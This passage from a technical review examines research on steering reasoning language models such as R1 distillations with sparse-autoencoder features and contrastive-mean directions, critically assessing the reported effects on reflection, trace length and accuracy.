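The confidence vector suppressed reflection far more than the reflection vector did, even at the latter's strongest setting (58.6). The features most active on reflection steps are therefore not the ones that control reflection best. The same difference between activation and effect separates ReasonScore from SAE-Steering. The reduction in reflection was smaller on other tests, at 30% on GPQA Diamond and 44% on KnowLogic.

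The team also learned a separate mix of the top three confidence vectors for each question. This improved accuracy by up to 4.66 percentage points over two baselines, with 13.69% fewer tokens. One of the baselines was SEAL, a steering method based on contrastive means.

### Encoding only what a step adds

A step's activation mixes what is new in the step with everything the model already knew. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, try to isolate the new part. Their encoder is a full language model, initialised from Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B, which reads a step $s$ with its context $C$ and compresses it into a sparse code $z$. The decoder, another language model, receives the context and the code and has to write out the step's tokens $t_1, \dots, t_L$:

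$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(t_i \mid C, z, t_{<i}) + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The decoder already has the context, so the code does not need to repeat it. If a step reuses a number from the question, for instance, the code only has to indicate which number. Training adjusts $\lambda$ to keep the total activation near a target of 10.

The team then trained small classifiers to predict properties of each step from its code. For comparison, they did the same with a token-level SAE whose features they combined across the step. Perplexity in the table is roughly the number of equally likely options that remain for the first token.

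| Property predicted | Simple baseline | Token-level SAE | Step-level, Qwen | Step-level, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| Correctness, MATH-500 | 70.7% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Logical fit with context, MATH-500 | 55.1% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| Error in step length, MATH-500 | 33.3 | 30.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Perplexity of first token, MATH-500 | 75.0 | 18.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

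The near-perfect results for length and first token are unsurprising, since the code is trained to reproduce the step. The token-level SAE did slightly better at predicting correctness on MATH-500. Because the encoder reads the finished step, the correctness result shows that a model can partly grade a step after writing it. It does not support Yang and colleagues' inference that models have some information about whether a step is correct before they write it.

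Unlike the others, this autoencoder does not decompose the activations of a fixed reasoning model, and its encoding has no more entries than the dense vector it comes from. On GSM8K, 29% of the entries were active per step in the Qwen version and 16% in the Llama version, compared with 0.13% in Galichin and colleagues' autoencoder. It was trained on written solutions and code instead of R1's traces, so its training text probably contained little reflection.

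The team tested whether the codes leave out the context by decoding them in the context of unrelated steps. Language-model judges rated the decoded text 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for independence from the original context. However, the judges had instructions to give high scores even to incoherent text, as long as it did not repeat that context.

The team used the codes to predict whether each solution was correct, which modestly improved voting. They sampled 16 solutions per problem and weighted each vote by its predicted correctness instead of taking a simple majority. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 46.2% to 46.8% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 16.6% to 19.4% for Llama-3.2-1B. When they used the Qwen version to weight answers from the 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, the R1 model solved one more problem on AIME 2024 and no additional problems on AIME 2025 or MATH-500.

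## What happens when a reflection feature is amplified or suppressed?

Steering is the most direct way to test whether a token-level feature affects the model. It can change the model's behaviour, the length of its trace and the number of problems it solves, and these need to be measured separately. A trace can grow because the model checks its work or because it repeats itself, and an extra check doesn't improve the score if the first answer was right. Most published results report length and accuracy because these are easy to measure automatically, while few experiments count the reflective behaviour itself.

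### Seven features in R1-Llama-8B

Galichin and colleagues tried ten features at steering strengths from 1 to 8 on MATH-500 and chose a strength of 2. They then amplified each of their 46 features on the same benchmark. Nine raised accuracy by at least 0.5 points, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4 points. They ran the full tests on the nine best features and on feature 3942, which had shortened the traces considerably with little loss of accuracy.

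The paper reports full results for seven of these ten features. In the table, accuracy is measured on the majority vote over four answers per question, and length is the average number of tokens.

| Feature amplified | Labelled as | AIME 2024 | Length | MATH-500 | Length | GPQA Diamond | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 12,400 | 93.2% | 3,900 | 50.0% | 7,900 |
| 3942 | – | 56.7% | 11,100 | 93.0% | 3,400 | 46.5% | 6,700 |
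| 4395 | Reflection | 56.7% | 14,700 | 95.4% | 4,100 | 52.0% | 8,500 |
| 16441 | – | 60.0% | 14,000 | 95.0% | 4,100 | 54.0% | 8,300 |
| 16778 | – | 56.7% | 14,100 | 94.0% | 4,700 | 51.0% | 9,000 |
| 25953 | Exploration | 60.0% | 12,800 | 94.2% | 4,200 | 53.0% | 8,100 |
| 46691 | Reflection | 56.7% | 14,000 | 94.2% | 4,200 | 54.0% | 8,000 |
| 61104 | Uncertainty | 66.7% | 12,000 | 95.0% | 3,600 | 53.0% | 7,500 |

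The paper's introduction reports gains of 13.4 points on AIME 2024, 2.2 on MATH-500 and 4 on GPQA Diamond, and traces that are 18.5%, 20.5% and 13.9% longer. Each figure is the highest in its column, and they come from different features. On MATH-500, feature 4395 produced the 2.2-point gain with traces only 5% longer, while feature 16778 produced the 20.5% increase in length with a gain of 0.8 points. On AIME 2024, feature 61104 produced the 13.4-point gain with traces 3% shorter than normal.

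Across the seven features, the correlation between length and accuracy is about 0.2 on MATH-500, −0.4 on AIME 2024 and 0.5 on GPQA Diamond, where it is positive only because of feature 3942. Seven points are too few to establish a relationship, but these results are not evidence that the features improve accuracy by making the model think for longer.

Feature 61104 is also odd for an uncertainty feature because amplifying it shortened the traces on all three benchmarks. More doubt should presumably lead to more second thoughts and longer traces.

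### How solid are the accuracy gains?

The gain of 13.4 points on AIME 2024 means that the steered model solved 20 problems instead of 16. The standard error of a single score is about 9 points. The result is inconclusive even in the most favourable case, where the steered model solved the same 16 problems and four more. If steering had no effect and each of those four changes was equally likely to go either way, all four would go in the same direction one time in eight. Feature 61104 was also the best of seven features, which makes it more likely that its gain was due to chance.

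Steering with each of the seven features gave a higher score on AIME 2024 than the unsteered model, including feature 3942, which lowered scores on the other two tests. However, the seven comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same unsteered run. If that run had solved 18 problems instead of 16, only steering with feature 61104 would have given a higher score.

MATH-500 has more problems, so it can detect smaller effects. With feature 4395, the model solved 11 more problems than without steering. The paper does not report how many answers changed in each direction, which affects how likely this gap is to occur by chance. If 18 problems went from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. However, Galichin and colleagues had selected the features for their performance on the same 500 problems, so a high score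 there is weaker evidence of a real effect.

The screening results are close to what chance would produce. If the difference between two unsteered runs has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, about 11 of the 46 features would appear to gain at least 0.5 points even if none had any effect. In the screening, nine features gained that much. Some of these gains may be real, but most of the 46 features have no demonstrated benefit for accuracy.

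GPQA Diamond was not used in the selection, so it is the fairer test. For six of the seven features, steering raised the number of questions answered correctly by two to eight. But the unsteered model scored 54.0% in the March 2025 preprint and 50.0% in the published version, a difference as large as the best gain from steering. In the preprint, Galichin and colleagues steered four other features and measured pass@1, the accuracy of individual answers without voting. The published version used majority voting, which should normally raise a score, so the difference probably comes from sampling noise or a change in the set-up.

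| Feature amplified (preprint) | AIME 2024 | Length | MATH-500 | Length | GPQA Diamond | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 12,000 | 91.0% | 3,700 | 54.0% | 7,900 |
| 15136 | 60.0% | 13,800 | 89.6% | 4,300 | 50.5% | 8,900 |
| 17456 | 50.0% | 14,200 | 93.0% | 4,200 | 53.0% | 8,700 |
| 46379 | 53.3% | 15,500 | 92.4% | 4,400 | 55.5% | 9,000 |
| 62777 | 56.6% | 12,900 | 93.0% | 4,100 | 48.5% | 8,300 |

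In the preprint, three of the four features lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond, by as much as 5.5 points. Feature 15136 raised accuracy the most on AIME 2024, by 13.4 points, but was the only one to lower it on MATH-500. The effect on accuracy therefore depends heavily on the feature, the benchmark and probably the run.

The effect on length is more consistent. All four features in the preprint lengthened the traces on all three tests, by 5% to 29%, and five of the seven in the published version did so, by 1% to 21%. Khamadeev and Galichin give a range of 13% to 20%, which leaves out the weaker features and the two that shortened the traces.

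### Is the extra length reflection?

In the published paper's opening example, the model has to convert the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. Without steering, it writes a trace of about 1,500 tokens and gives the correct answer. With a reasoning feature amplified, it gives the same answer, but the trace grows to about 2,000 tokens. Near the end, the model writes "I think I've covered all the bases here" and lists what it has checked. This is verification, or at least a report of it, but the model did not need the longer trace to answer correctly.

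Galichin and colleagues do not count such passages across the benchmarks, so their results don't show how much of the added length is reflection. Their earlier GPT-4o labels describe changes in individual texts, not how often those changes occur. RISE's counts of reflection steps are stronger evidence on this point.

The published paper also reports no run with a randomly chosen feature or a random direction of the same size. Any disturbance at layer 19 might cause the model to write something inconsistent and then spend a few hundred tokens correcting it. The trace would then be longer and contain more reflection, even if the direction had nothing to do with reflection.

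Steering with a single feature can easily have side effects. Duan (*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, 2026) added the decoder directions of 300 features in each of four ordinary models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and measured how consistently each feature changed the logits across contexts and how many features in a later layer it disturbed. Simple statistics collected before steering, such as how closely a decoder direction resembles its neighbours, partly predicted both. In Llama-3.1-8B, using these statistics to choose features reduced the disturbance to other features but did not make the effects more consistent. Nobody has applied such screening to the 46 reasoning features.

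### Restarting, doubting, recalling, concluding

Troitskii and colleagues first tested the effect on behaviour by steering R1-Llama-8B with each of their 50 features that promote "wait" and 50 that suppress it, at ten strengths. All 1,000 continuations started from the same unfinished trace, in which the model looks for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Steering began just before the first "wait" and lasted up to 200 tokens.

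The team scales each addition to the size of the activation:

$$a' = a + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert a \rVert}{\lVert v_k \rVert}\,v_k$$

At $\alpha = 1.5$, the added vector is one and a half times as long as the original activation. If the two are perpendicular, their sum is 1.8 times as long as the original. The next layer rescales its input to a standard size before processing it, which reduces the original content to about 55% of its usual strength. This is a drastic intervention, which matters when interpreting the steered text.

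Four patterns stood out among the continuations:

- **Restarting.** The model wrote that it should go back to the beginning and try another approach, and repeated this in several variations.
- **Doubt.** The text filled up with "I don't know", to the point where the sentences stopped making sense.
- **Recall.** The model suddenly remembered something unrelated, such as "Goldlerian Numbers" or a study about the US government.
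- **Concluding.** The model reasoned that one of the primes must be 2, declared this the only solution and ended its reasoning. Subtracting the same feature made it ask whether there was another possibility.

The last pattern is the most convincing, because amplifying and suppressing the feature have opposite effects and both texts remain coherent. In the restarting example, the model repeatedly writes that it will try a new approach without starting one. This could come from a feature that represents going back, but a feature that promotes the phrase "go back" would probably produce it too. This ambiguity is worse in the doubt example. All the examples use the same prompt, so it is also unclear how often each feature has its effect on other problems.

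Amplifying many of the promoters did little more than make the model repeat "wait", and subtracting them made the word disappear. To check the whole set, the team measured how many characters the model wrote before its next "wait". Amplifying the suppressors delayed the word considerably, as expected. Amplifying the promoters should have made it appear sooner but delayed it slightly on average, which the team attributes to amplifying them too strongly.

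They then tested four features on 100 MATH-500 problems where the unsteered model had written "wait". Steering the whole response damaged the text, so they steered only the first 100 tokens, at a strength of 1.5. GPT-5-nano scored the steered text from 1 to 100 on how well it matched the intended behaviour.

| Feature amplified | Effect on "wait" | Problems solved | Median change in length | Judge's score |
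|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81 | – | – |
| 188 | Suppresses | 84 | +28% | 83 |
| 744 | Suppresses | 81 | +39% | 58 |
| 25929 | Suppresses | 79 | +21% | 31 |
| 31748 | Promotes | 61 | +45% | 36 |

Trace length, accuracy and behaviour did not change together. Feature 31748 produced the greatest increase in length and by far the worst accuracy, but the judge saw only a weak match with the intended behaviour. Feature 188 had the clearest effect on behaviour, but the three additional problems solved are well within the noise. Feature 744 made the traces 39% longer without changing the number of correct answers.

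The loss of 20 problems with feature 31748 is unlikely to be due to chance. Even in the noisiest route to 61, where steering corrected all 19 original mistakes and introduced 39 new ones, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Part of the loss could still be indirect, because the team capped responses at 7,500 tokens and a longer trace was more likely to be cut off before the model gave its answer.

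Steering with each of the four features lengthened the traces, whether the feature promotes or suppresses "wait". The median increases ranged from 310 to 526 tokens, although steering lasted for only 100, so most of the extra text came after the intervention had ended. Each feature may start a line of reasoning that the model then continues, or the strong steering may produce a confused passage from which the model has to recover. Steering with a random vector of the same magnitude would help distinguish these explanations, but Troitskii and colleagues did not test this. After reading some of the texts, they also suspect that the judge's scores are too low, which would mean that the behavioural effects are stronger than the table shows.

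### Two peculiarities of the full-size R1

Goodfire is the only group to have published steering results for the full-size R1, and it describes two effects that it had not seen in ordinary models. The first is that steering R1 worked only if it began after an opening phrase such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…", whereas steering usually begins with the first token of a response. More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,".

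Goodfire hypothesises that these openings were so common in training that R1 processes them as part of the prompt, and that its response effectively begins afterwards. Goodfire bases this on the position of attention sinks, which are tokens with much larger activations than normal. It finds them at the very start of the response in other models, but towards the end of the opening phrase in R1.

A more mechanical explanation is also possible. Activations at the sinks are many times larger than usual, so a steering vector of fixed size has little effect on them once the next layer rescales the sum. This would explain a lack of effect at the sinks, but not at the ordinary tokens around them. Goodfire does not describe how early steering failed. If it left the text unchanged, either explanation could be right, but incoherent text would be evidence against the mechanical one.

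The second effect is that, as some features in R1 were amplified more strongly, the steered behaviour appeared and then disappeared before the text became incoherent. In an ordinary model, by contrast, amplifying a feature for dogs produces more and more text about dogs until the output becomes incoherent. In one example, Goodfire asked R1 to multiply 1024 by 2 while amplifying a feature for division. The other example used the "Answer Quickly" feature. In both, Goodfire marks strengths of 5 to 7, on a scale up to 10, as successful.

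Goodfire's working hypothesis is that R1 implicitly detects when its internal state has become too confused, and corrects course. Training on hard problems might reward this, since a model has to detect that an approach is failing before it can abandon it. If so, the effect would be a kind of reflection, and it would make reasoning models harder to control through steering.

The company presents this as an early observation, not yet investigated systematically, and two examples cannot establish it. A simpler possibility is that the correction happens in the text. R1 might write that it should divide, then return to multiplication because the question uses the word "times". The traces would show whether this happens. Steering DeepSeek's base model in the same way would also help, because the original behaviour should not return there if the hypothesis is right.

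Later experiments on smaller models have not reproduced the effect, but they were not designed to look for it. Fang and colleagues found that most features caused repetition in R1-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B when the strength was too high, and Troitskii and colleagues saw the same with features that promote "wait". Neither group reports a return to normal behaviour at intermediate strengths. The distilled models may also lack something that R1 acquired through reinforcement learning. Until someone tests this, a feature that seems to do nothing in R1 at a high strength may have a clear effect at a lower one.

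### Steering after a wrong answer

Amplification could be more useful if applied only when needed. Fang and colleagues tried this on responses in which R1-Llama-8B or Qwen3-8B had reached a wrong answer. They added "wait" to the end of the reasoning so that the model would continue, and amplified a strategy feature as it did. A small network, the router, chose among 15 features based on the reasoning so far. They had trained the router on examples in which steering with a given feature led to the right answer.

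| Wrong answers corrected | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, "wait" only | 21% | 1% | 6% |
| R1-Llama-8B, "wait" and steering | 33% | 6% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, "wait" only | 18% | 7% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B, "wait" and steering | 24% | 14% | 12% |

Steering helped in all six comparisons, by 7 points on average. This is better evidence of a benefit than the gains on AIME 2024, at least for R1-Llama-8B on MATH-500, where there were 495 wrong responses to test. Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 had only 73 wrong responses, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely.

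The 7 points come from an experiment that contains only wrong answers, so they are not a gain in benchmark accuracy. In practice, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, and steering could also make a model reconsider a correct answer and change it to a wrong one. Even if steering were applied only to wrong answers, overall accuracy would rise by only 1.5 points, because the 495 wrong responses are 12.4% of the 4,000 that the team sampled for MATH-500, and steering would correct another 12% of them.

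It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to reflection. The router could choose features for problem understanding, planning or hypothesis reasoning as well as for backtracking and verification, and the results do not show which ones it used. A geometry problem in the paper illustrates the difficulty. The unsteered model continues by recalling that the area of a triangle is 40√3. When steered with the backtracking feature, it recalls the same area "in the initial calculation". This wording refers to an earlier step, but the model has not found a mistake in that step.

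### Subtracting a feature

If a feature drives reflection, suppressing it should make reflection rarer. The preprint by Galichin and colleagues includes a few examples of suppression at a strength of −4, in which the model must find the path through a grid that collects the most coins. When feature 17456 is suppressed, the model answers in two short sentences that name a method and the value to return, whereas when the feature is amplified, the model considers a second method and proposes to compare the results. Suppressing features 15136 and 46379 also led to brief, direct answers. These are selected examples, and the preprint's benchmark table covers only amplification, so they do not show how often suppression has this effect or how it affects accuracy.

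Fang and colleagues measured all three outcomes in a small experiment. They subtracted their verification feature from the last layer of R1-Llama-8B at every token while the model worked on AIME 2024.

| | Normal | Verification feature subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Verifications per response | 13 | 9 |
| Tokens per response | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Problems solved | 46.7% | 43.3% |

The team reported 30% fewer verifications and 14% shorter traces. Verifications fell partly because shorter traces have less room for them. Their frequency per thousand tokens fell from about 0.93 to 0.75, or by roughly a fifth. Accuracy fell by one problem out of 30, which is too small a difference to show whether the lost verifications mattered.

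The result is equally consistent with a feature that contributes to verification and with a last-layer feature that merely promotes phrases like "another approach". Either way, the model kept most of its verifications, as it kept most of its reflection steps when RISE removed the corresponding component.

### Why suppression can make a trace longer

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng and colleagues report the opposite effect on length. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 13 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using the model's traces for mathematics problems. They suppressed three features during the thinking section of the model's response by multiplying each feature's activation by a factor between 0.9 and 0. Unlike subtraction, this has no effect where the feature is inactive.

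| Change when suppressed | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective markers per 1,000 tokens | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| LaTeX expressions per 1,000 tokens | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
| Final answers still in the required box | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Distinct words as a share of all tokens | −63% | −37% | −42% |

The reflective markers are 16 words and phrases such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me". When feature 4416 was suppressed, these markers became rarer but the output was five times as long as normal, so output length is a poor measure of reflection.

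Cheng and colleagues interpret the results for feature 28634 as compensation. They argue that when the model loses a central component of its reasoning, it writes more reflective phrases and keeps going without making progress. They also conclude that reasoning and formatting depend on shared features, because suppressing any of the three features disrupted the mathematical notation and the boxed answers.

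Both findings have a simpler explanation. The model normally writes its formatted solution after the thinking section. If suppression prevents it from ending that section, the response becomes very long, contains less formal notation and never reaches a boxed answer. This one failure would account for three of the five rows in the table. Repetition could also explain the rise in reflective markers without any compensation. A repeated 30-token passage that contains one "wait" has about 33 markers per 1,000 tokens. The list of markers also includes both "wait" and "but wait", so a simple count would include some phrases twice.

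A lower share of distinct words does not necessarily indicate more repetitive text, because the share falls as any text gets longer and common words recur. As a rough rule for ordinary prose, the number of distinct words grows with the square root of length. Under this rule, the three increases in length alone would lower the share by about 58%, 56% and 30%. The text for feature 4416 is more varied than the rule predicts, and only the text for feature 8893 is much less varied.

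The choice of features limits what the experiment can show about reflection. Cheng and colleagues chose the three features for their total activity, not for any link to doubt or checking. Feature 4416 reaches an activation of about 75 regardless of difficulty, compared with about 53 for feature 8893, which ranks second. Its most characteristic contexts include both "Wait, let's see" and the calculation of 8.97 squared. A feature this strong and constant may represent something common to all traces. Removing it would push the model into a state it never encounters in normal use, and the model would break down whether or not the feature had anything to do with reflection.

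The SAE itself could also cause some of the damage. Cheng and colleagues do not make clear how they return the altered feature activations to the model. If the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation, everything the SAE fails to capture is lost. With only about 20 active features per token, this loss could be substantial, and it would affect all three experiments alike. Running the model with the SAE in place but no feature suppressed would measure the effect of this loss. Suppressing equally active features that respond to something other than doubt would then show whether the choice of feature matters. Cheng and colleagues report neither comparison and give no accuracy figures.

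## How do dictionary features compare with contrastive-mean directions?

The steering directions in the previous section all came from a dictionary. A contrastive-mean direction can also steer a model and doesn't need one, so training a dictionary for steering is worthwhile only if its features give better control. Dictionary features gave better control in the most direct test on reasoning strategies, but contrastive-mean directions did better on a large general benchmark.

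### From labelled sentences to a direction

Venhoff and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, such as probability, causal reasoning and lateral thinking. R1-Llama-8B and two distilled Qwen models answered them in up to 1,000 tokens each. GPT-4o then split the reasoning chains into passages and assigned each one of six labels. For every labelled passage, the researchers averaged the activations over the token before it and its first few tokens, where the model starts the behaviour. They then subtracted the overall average to get one candidate direction per layer.

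To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the direction $u$ to the activation $a$ would change the model's next-token prediction:

$$\Delta L \approx u^{\top}\, \nabla_a L$$

Troitskii and colleagues used this linear approximation for their crosscoder. The measure $L$ is the KL divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. If $L$ compares the steered prediction with the unsteered one, the formula as published always gives zero, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been added, and the slope at a minimum is zero. The actual calculation must therefore differ from the published formula.

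The team skipped early layers where the directions closely resembled the embeddings of particular tokens, so in R1-Llama-8B they steered all four behaviours, including backtracking and uncertainty, at layer 12 of 32. On 50 new tasks, adding a direction made its behaviour more common and subtracting it made the behaviour less common.

GPT-4o labelled the text used both to build the directions and to test them. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes missed a behaviour or labelled one that was not there. In a published example about drawing cards, it labelled "Hmm, let's see" as uncertainty. If many passages are like this, the uncertainty direction is partly an average of the activations around "Hmm".

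### One direction as a sum of many

The two kinds of direction are closely related. An SAE writes an activation as $x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + e$, where $e$ is the reconstruction error. Averaging this over the examples with the behaviour (+) and without it (−), then subtracting, gives

$$u = \sum_{i} \big(\bar z_i^{+} - \bar z_i^{-}\big)\, d_i \;+\; \big(\bar e^{+} - \bar e^{-}\big)$$

Subtracting one mean from the other cancels the offset $b$, so a contrastive-mean direction is the sum of all the feature directions, each weighted by how much more active the feature is when the behaviour occurs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive this for two styles of written solution in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. Steering with a single SAE feature uses only one term of the sum.

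Discarding the rest helps if it consists of other behaviours. Labelling errors alone can mix two behaviours in a contrastive-mean direction. Suppose the true directions for backtracking, $b$, and uncertainty, $c$, are perpendicular and equal in length, and 20% of the passages GPT-4o labels as each behaviour actually show the other. The two contrastive-mean directions are then $0.8b + 0.2c$ and $0.2b + 0.8c$, and their cosine similarity is 0.47 instead of zero. Venhoff and colleagues found a moderate positive similarity between their uncertainty and backtracking directions. They attribute it to models often expressing doubt before they change approach, but mislabelled passages would have the same effect.

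Keeping only one dictionary feature loses part of the behaviour if the dictionary has split it across several. If backtracking consists of $n$ equally strong, perpendicular features, each has a cosine similarity of only $1/\sqrt{n}$ with their sum, or 0.5 for four features. The contrastive mean includes all of them without anyone having to find them.

The dictionary may also have no feature for the behaviour. In that case, the behaviour's direction is in the SAE's error term, which the average includes but the SAE's features leave out. Li and colleagues drop this term by assuming that the error is about the same for every token. That assumption fails when the dictionary lacks the feature, which is also when the average would be most useful.

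An apparent example of such a gap comes from *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering* (Xie, 2025), which compared prompts that asked Gemma-2-9B to include a certain word with prompts that did not. The ten most active features were nearly the same in both cases, which left no feature to select.

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, which introduced RISE, argues more broadly that contrastive-mean directions work for opposites such as happy and sad but are less suited to reasoning behaviours, which overlap and are hard to annotate at scale. The difficulty of annotation also affects RISE's own reflection vector, which depends on GPT-5's labels.

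### The direct comparison on reasoning strategies

Fang and colleagues compared SAE-Steering with contrastive-mean directions built in the style of Venhoff and colleagues. They continued 200 partial responses to AIME 2024 and 2025 problems and 200 to GPQA questions, each with and without steering. Three language models voted on whether the steered text showed more of the target strategy. Each cell in the table gives the success rate of the contrastive-mean direction, then that of the SAE feature.

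| Strategy | R1-Llama-8B, AIME | Qwen3-8B, AIME | R1-Llama-8B, GPQA | Qwen3-8B, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem understanding | 0.69 / 0.88 | 0.74 / 0.92 | 0.77 / 0.94 | 0.89 / 0.94 |
| Procedural planning | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.85 / 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.89 / 0.95 |
| Backtracking | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.78 | 0.61 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.81 |
| Multi-perspective verification | 0.48 / 0.76 | 0.51 / 0.70 | 0.52 / 0.93 | 0.55 / 0.82 |
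| Hypothesis reasoning | 0.34 / 0.41 | 0.52 / 0.65 | 0.51 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.89 |

The SAE features averaged 0.76 on AIME and 0.87 on GPQA, compared with 0.62 and 0.72 for the contrastive means. The SAE features scored higher in 19 of the 20 comparisons and tied in the other. On FinQA, a set of financial questions, the SAE features averaged 0.84 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.72 for the contrastive means.

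Verification accounts for 40% of the total lead. Without it, the average gap falls from 14.5 points to 11. The result for backtracking is much less clear. With R1-Llama-8B, the SAE feature led by 2 points on AIME, or four responses out of 200, and by 17 on GPQA. With Qwen3-8B, it led by 23 points on AIME and 1 on GPQA.

Each rate has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.07, so the 2-point gap is well within the noise, unlike the verification gaps. The true uncertainty on AIME is probably larger because the 200 responses come from only 60 problems, and responses to the same problem tend to be similar.

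### How fair was it?

GPT-4o chose the SAE features on validation data and was also one of the three test judges, so the results could have favoured features that it tends to score highly. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the scoring without it, counting a success only if both Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed. The SAE features averaged 0.72 against 0.58 on AIME and 0.82 against 0.69 on GPQA, almost the same gaps as before, so the shared judge explains little of the advantage. However, all the judges used the same instructions, which are biased towards visible wording.

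A bigger concern is that Fang and colleagues may have applied the two kinds of direction at different layers. The SAE features act on the last layer, but the paper does not report where the contrastive-mean directions were added. If they were added at layer 12 for R1-Llama-8B, as in Venhoff and colleagues' work, the experiment compares two layers as well as two kinds of direction. Since such judges favour last-layer steering, the difference in layer alone could greatly affect the results.

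The comparison also depends on steering strength. SAE-Steering searches downward for a strength, so each feature is applied at close to its maximum usable strength. The paper describes no such search for the contrastive means, and a direction applied too weakly will look ineffective even if it is accurate.

SAE-Steering also tested many candidates per strategy and kept the best, while the contrastive method produced only one. For R1-Llama-8B, there were 143 candidates for five strategies, or about 29 each. Suppose the true success rates of 29 candidates vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.1. Choosing the candidate that does best on 50 validation responses would then yield a feature with a true success rate about 0.17 above the average, which is more than the gap between the methods.

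A dictionary supplies many candidate directions, which is a real benefit, but contrastive means can also come in many versions. Venhoff and colleagues' procedure already produces one per layer, and different subsets of the labels would give more. Running those versions through the same validation test, with the same search for a steering strength, would show how much of SAE-Steering's lead comes from the dictionary. Until someone does this, the verification result is good evidence that SAE-Steering as a whole works better than an apparently untuned average, but much weaker evidence that SAE features are better directions.

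### Does better control lead to more correct answers?

Fang and colleagues also used both methods to correct wrong answers. On MATH-500, steering with SAE features corrected 33% of R1-Llama-8B's wrong responses, steering with contrastive means corrected 22%, and adding "wait" alone corrected 21%, so the contrastive means contributed almost nothing.

Across both models and three benchmarks, the SAE features led the contrastive-mean directions by 5 points on average. Five of the six gaps were between 3 and 6 points, and their confidence intervals overlap or touch. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the 3-point difference is about four responses.

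In this experiment, the SAE method had extra help from the router, which was trained on 4,919 problems to choose a feature for each response. Fang and colleagues do not explain how they chose a strategy for the contrastive means. The router takes directions as input, so it could also be trained on contrastive means. This would separate the value of the features from the value of choosing well among them.

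RISE outperformed SEAL and TIP by up to 4.66 points, but this comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of using dictionary features. RISE adapted its mix of confidence vectors to each question, whereas SEAL steers with a fixed contrastive mean and TIP penalises words that signal a switch to a new line of thought.

The gain could therefore come from the adaptation. Learning a separate strength for SEAL's vector on each question would be a fairer comparison, and learning a mix of three random directions would show what adaptation achieves alone. The result also does not show that a dictionary's reflection feature is better than an average over labelled reflection, because RISE's three vectors come from a search for low entropy.

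### The wider dispute over SAEs and simple averages

Outside reasoning, the best-known evidence favours contrastive means. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) tested steering methods on two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for SAE features. For each concept, the contrastive mean used 72 texts that a language model wrote to express it and 72 of the Gemma model's ordinary responses as negative examples. The SAE method used the decoder direction of the labelled feature.

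A language model then rated the steered responses from 0 to 2 on whether the concept was present, whether the response followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

| | Contrastive mean | SAE feature |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| Steering, Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
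| Steering, Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| Steering, Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Steering, average | 0.239 | 0.165 |
| Detecting the concept, average | 0.942 | 0.695 |

Detection measures how well the direction separates texts with the concept from texts without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both methods steered poorly compared with asking for the concept in the prompt, which scored 0.894. The gap between averages and SAEs was much smaller in the later layer of each model. If the same holds for R1-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B, testing at the last layer favours SAEs, which might partly explain why Fang and colleagues' result differs from this one.

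Relying on Neuronpedia's feature labels put the SAEs at a disadvantage. If a label was wrong, the contrastive mean was still computed from examples of the labelled concept, while the SAE method steered with a feature for something else. Wu and colleagues accept that automatic labels account for part of the SAEs' poor performance. When they instead chose the feature that best separated the 144 training texts, the detection score rose to 0.917 but the steering score fell slightly to 0.157. Features chosen for their activations detected concepts well but steered badly, a weakness Fang and colleagues also see in ReasonScore.

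Two replies argue that SAE features can match contrastive-mean directions if the features are selected better. With Arad and colleagues' output filter, SAE features scored well above contrastive-mean directions in Gemma-2-9B, though the filter seems to remove the harder concepts from the comparison.

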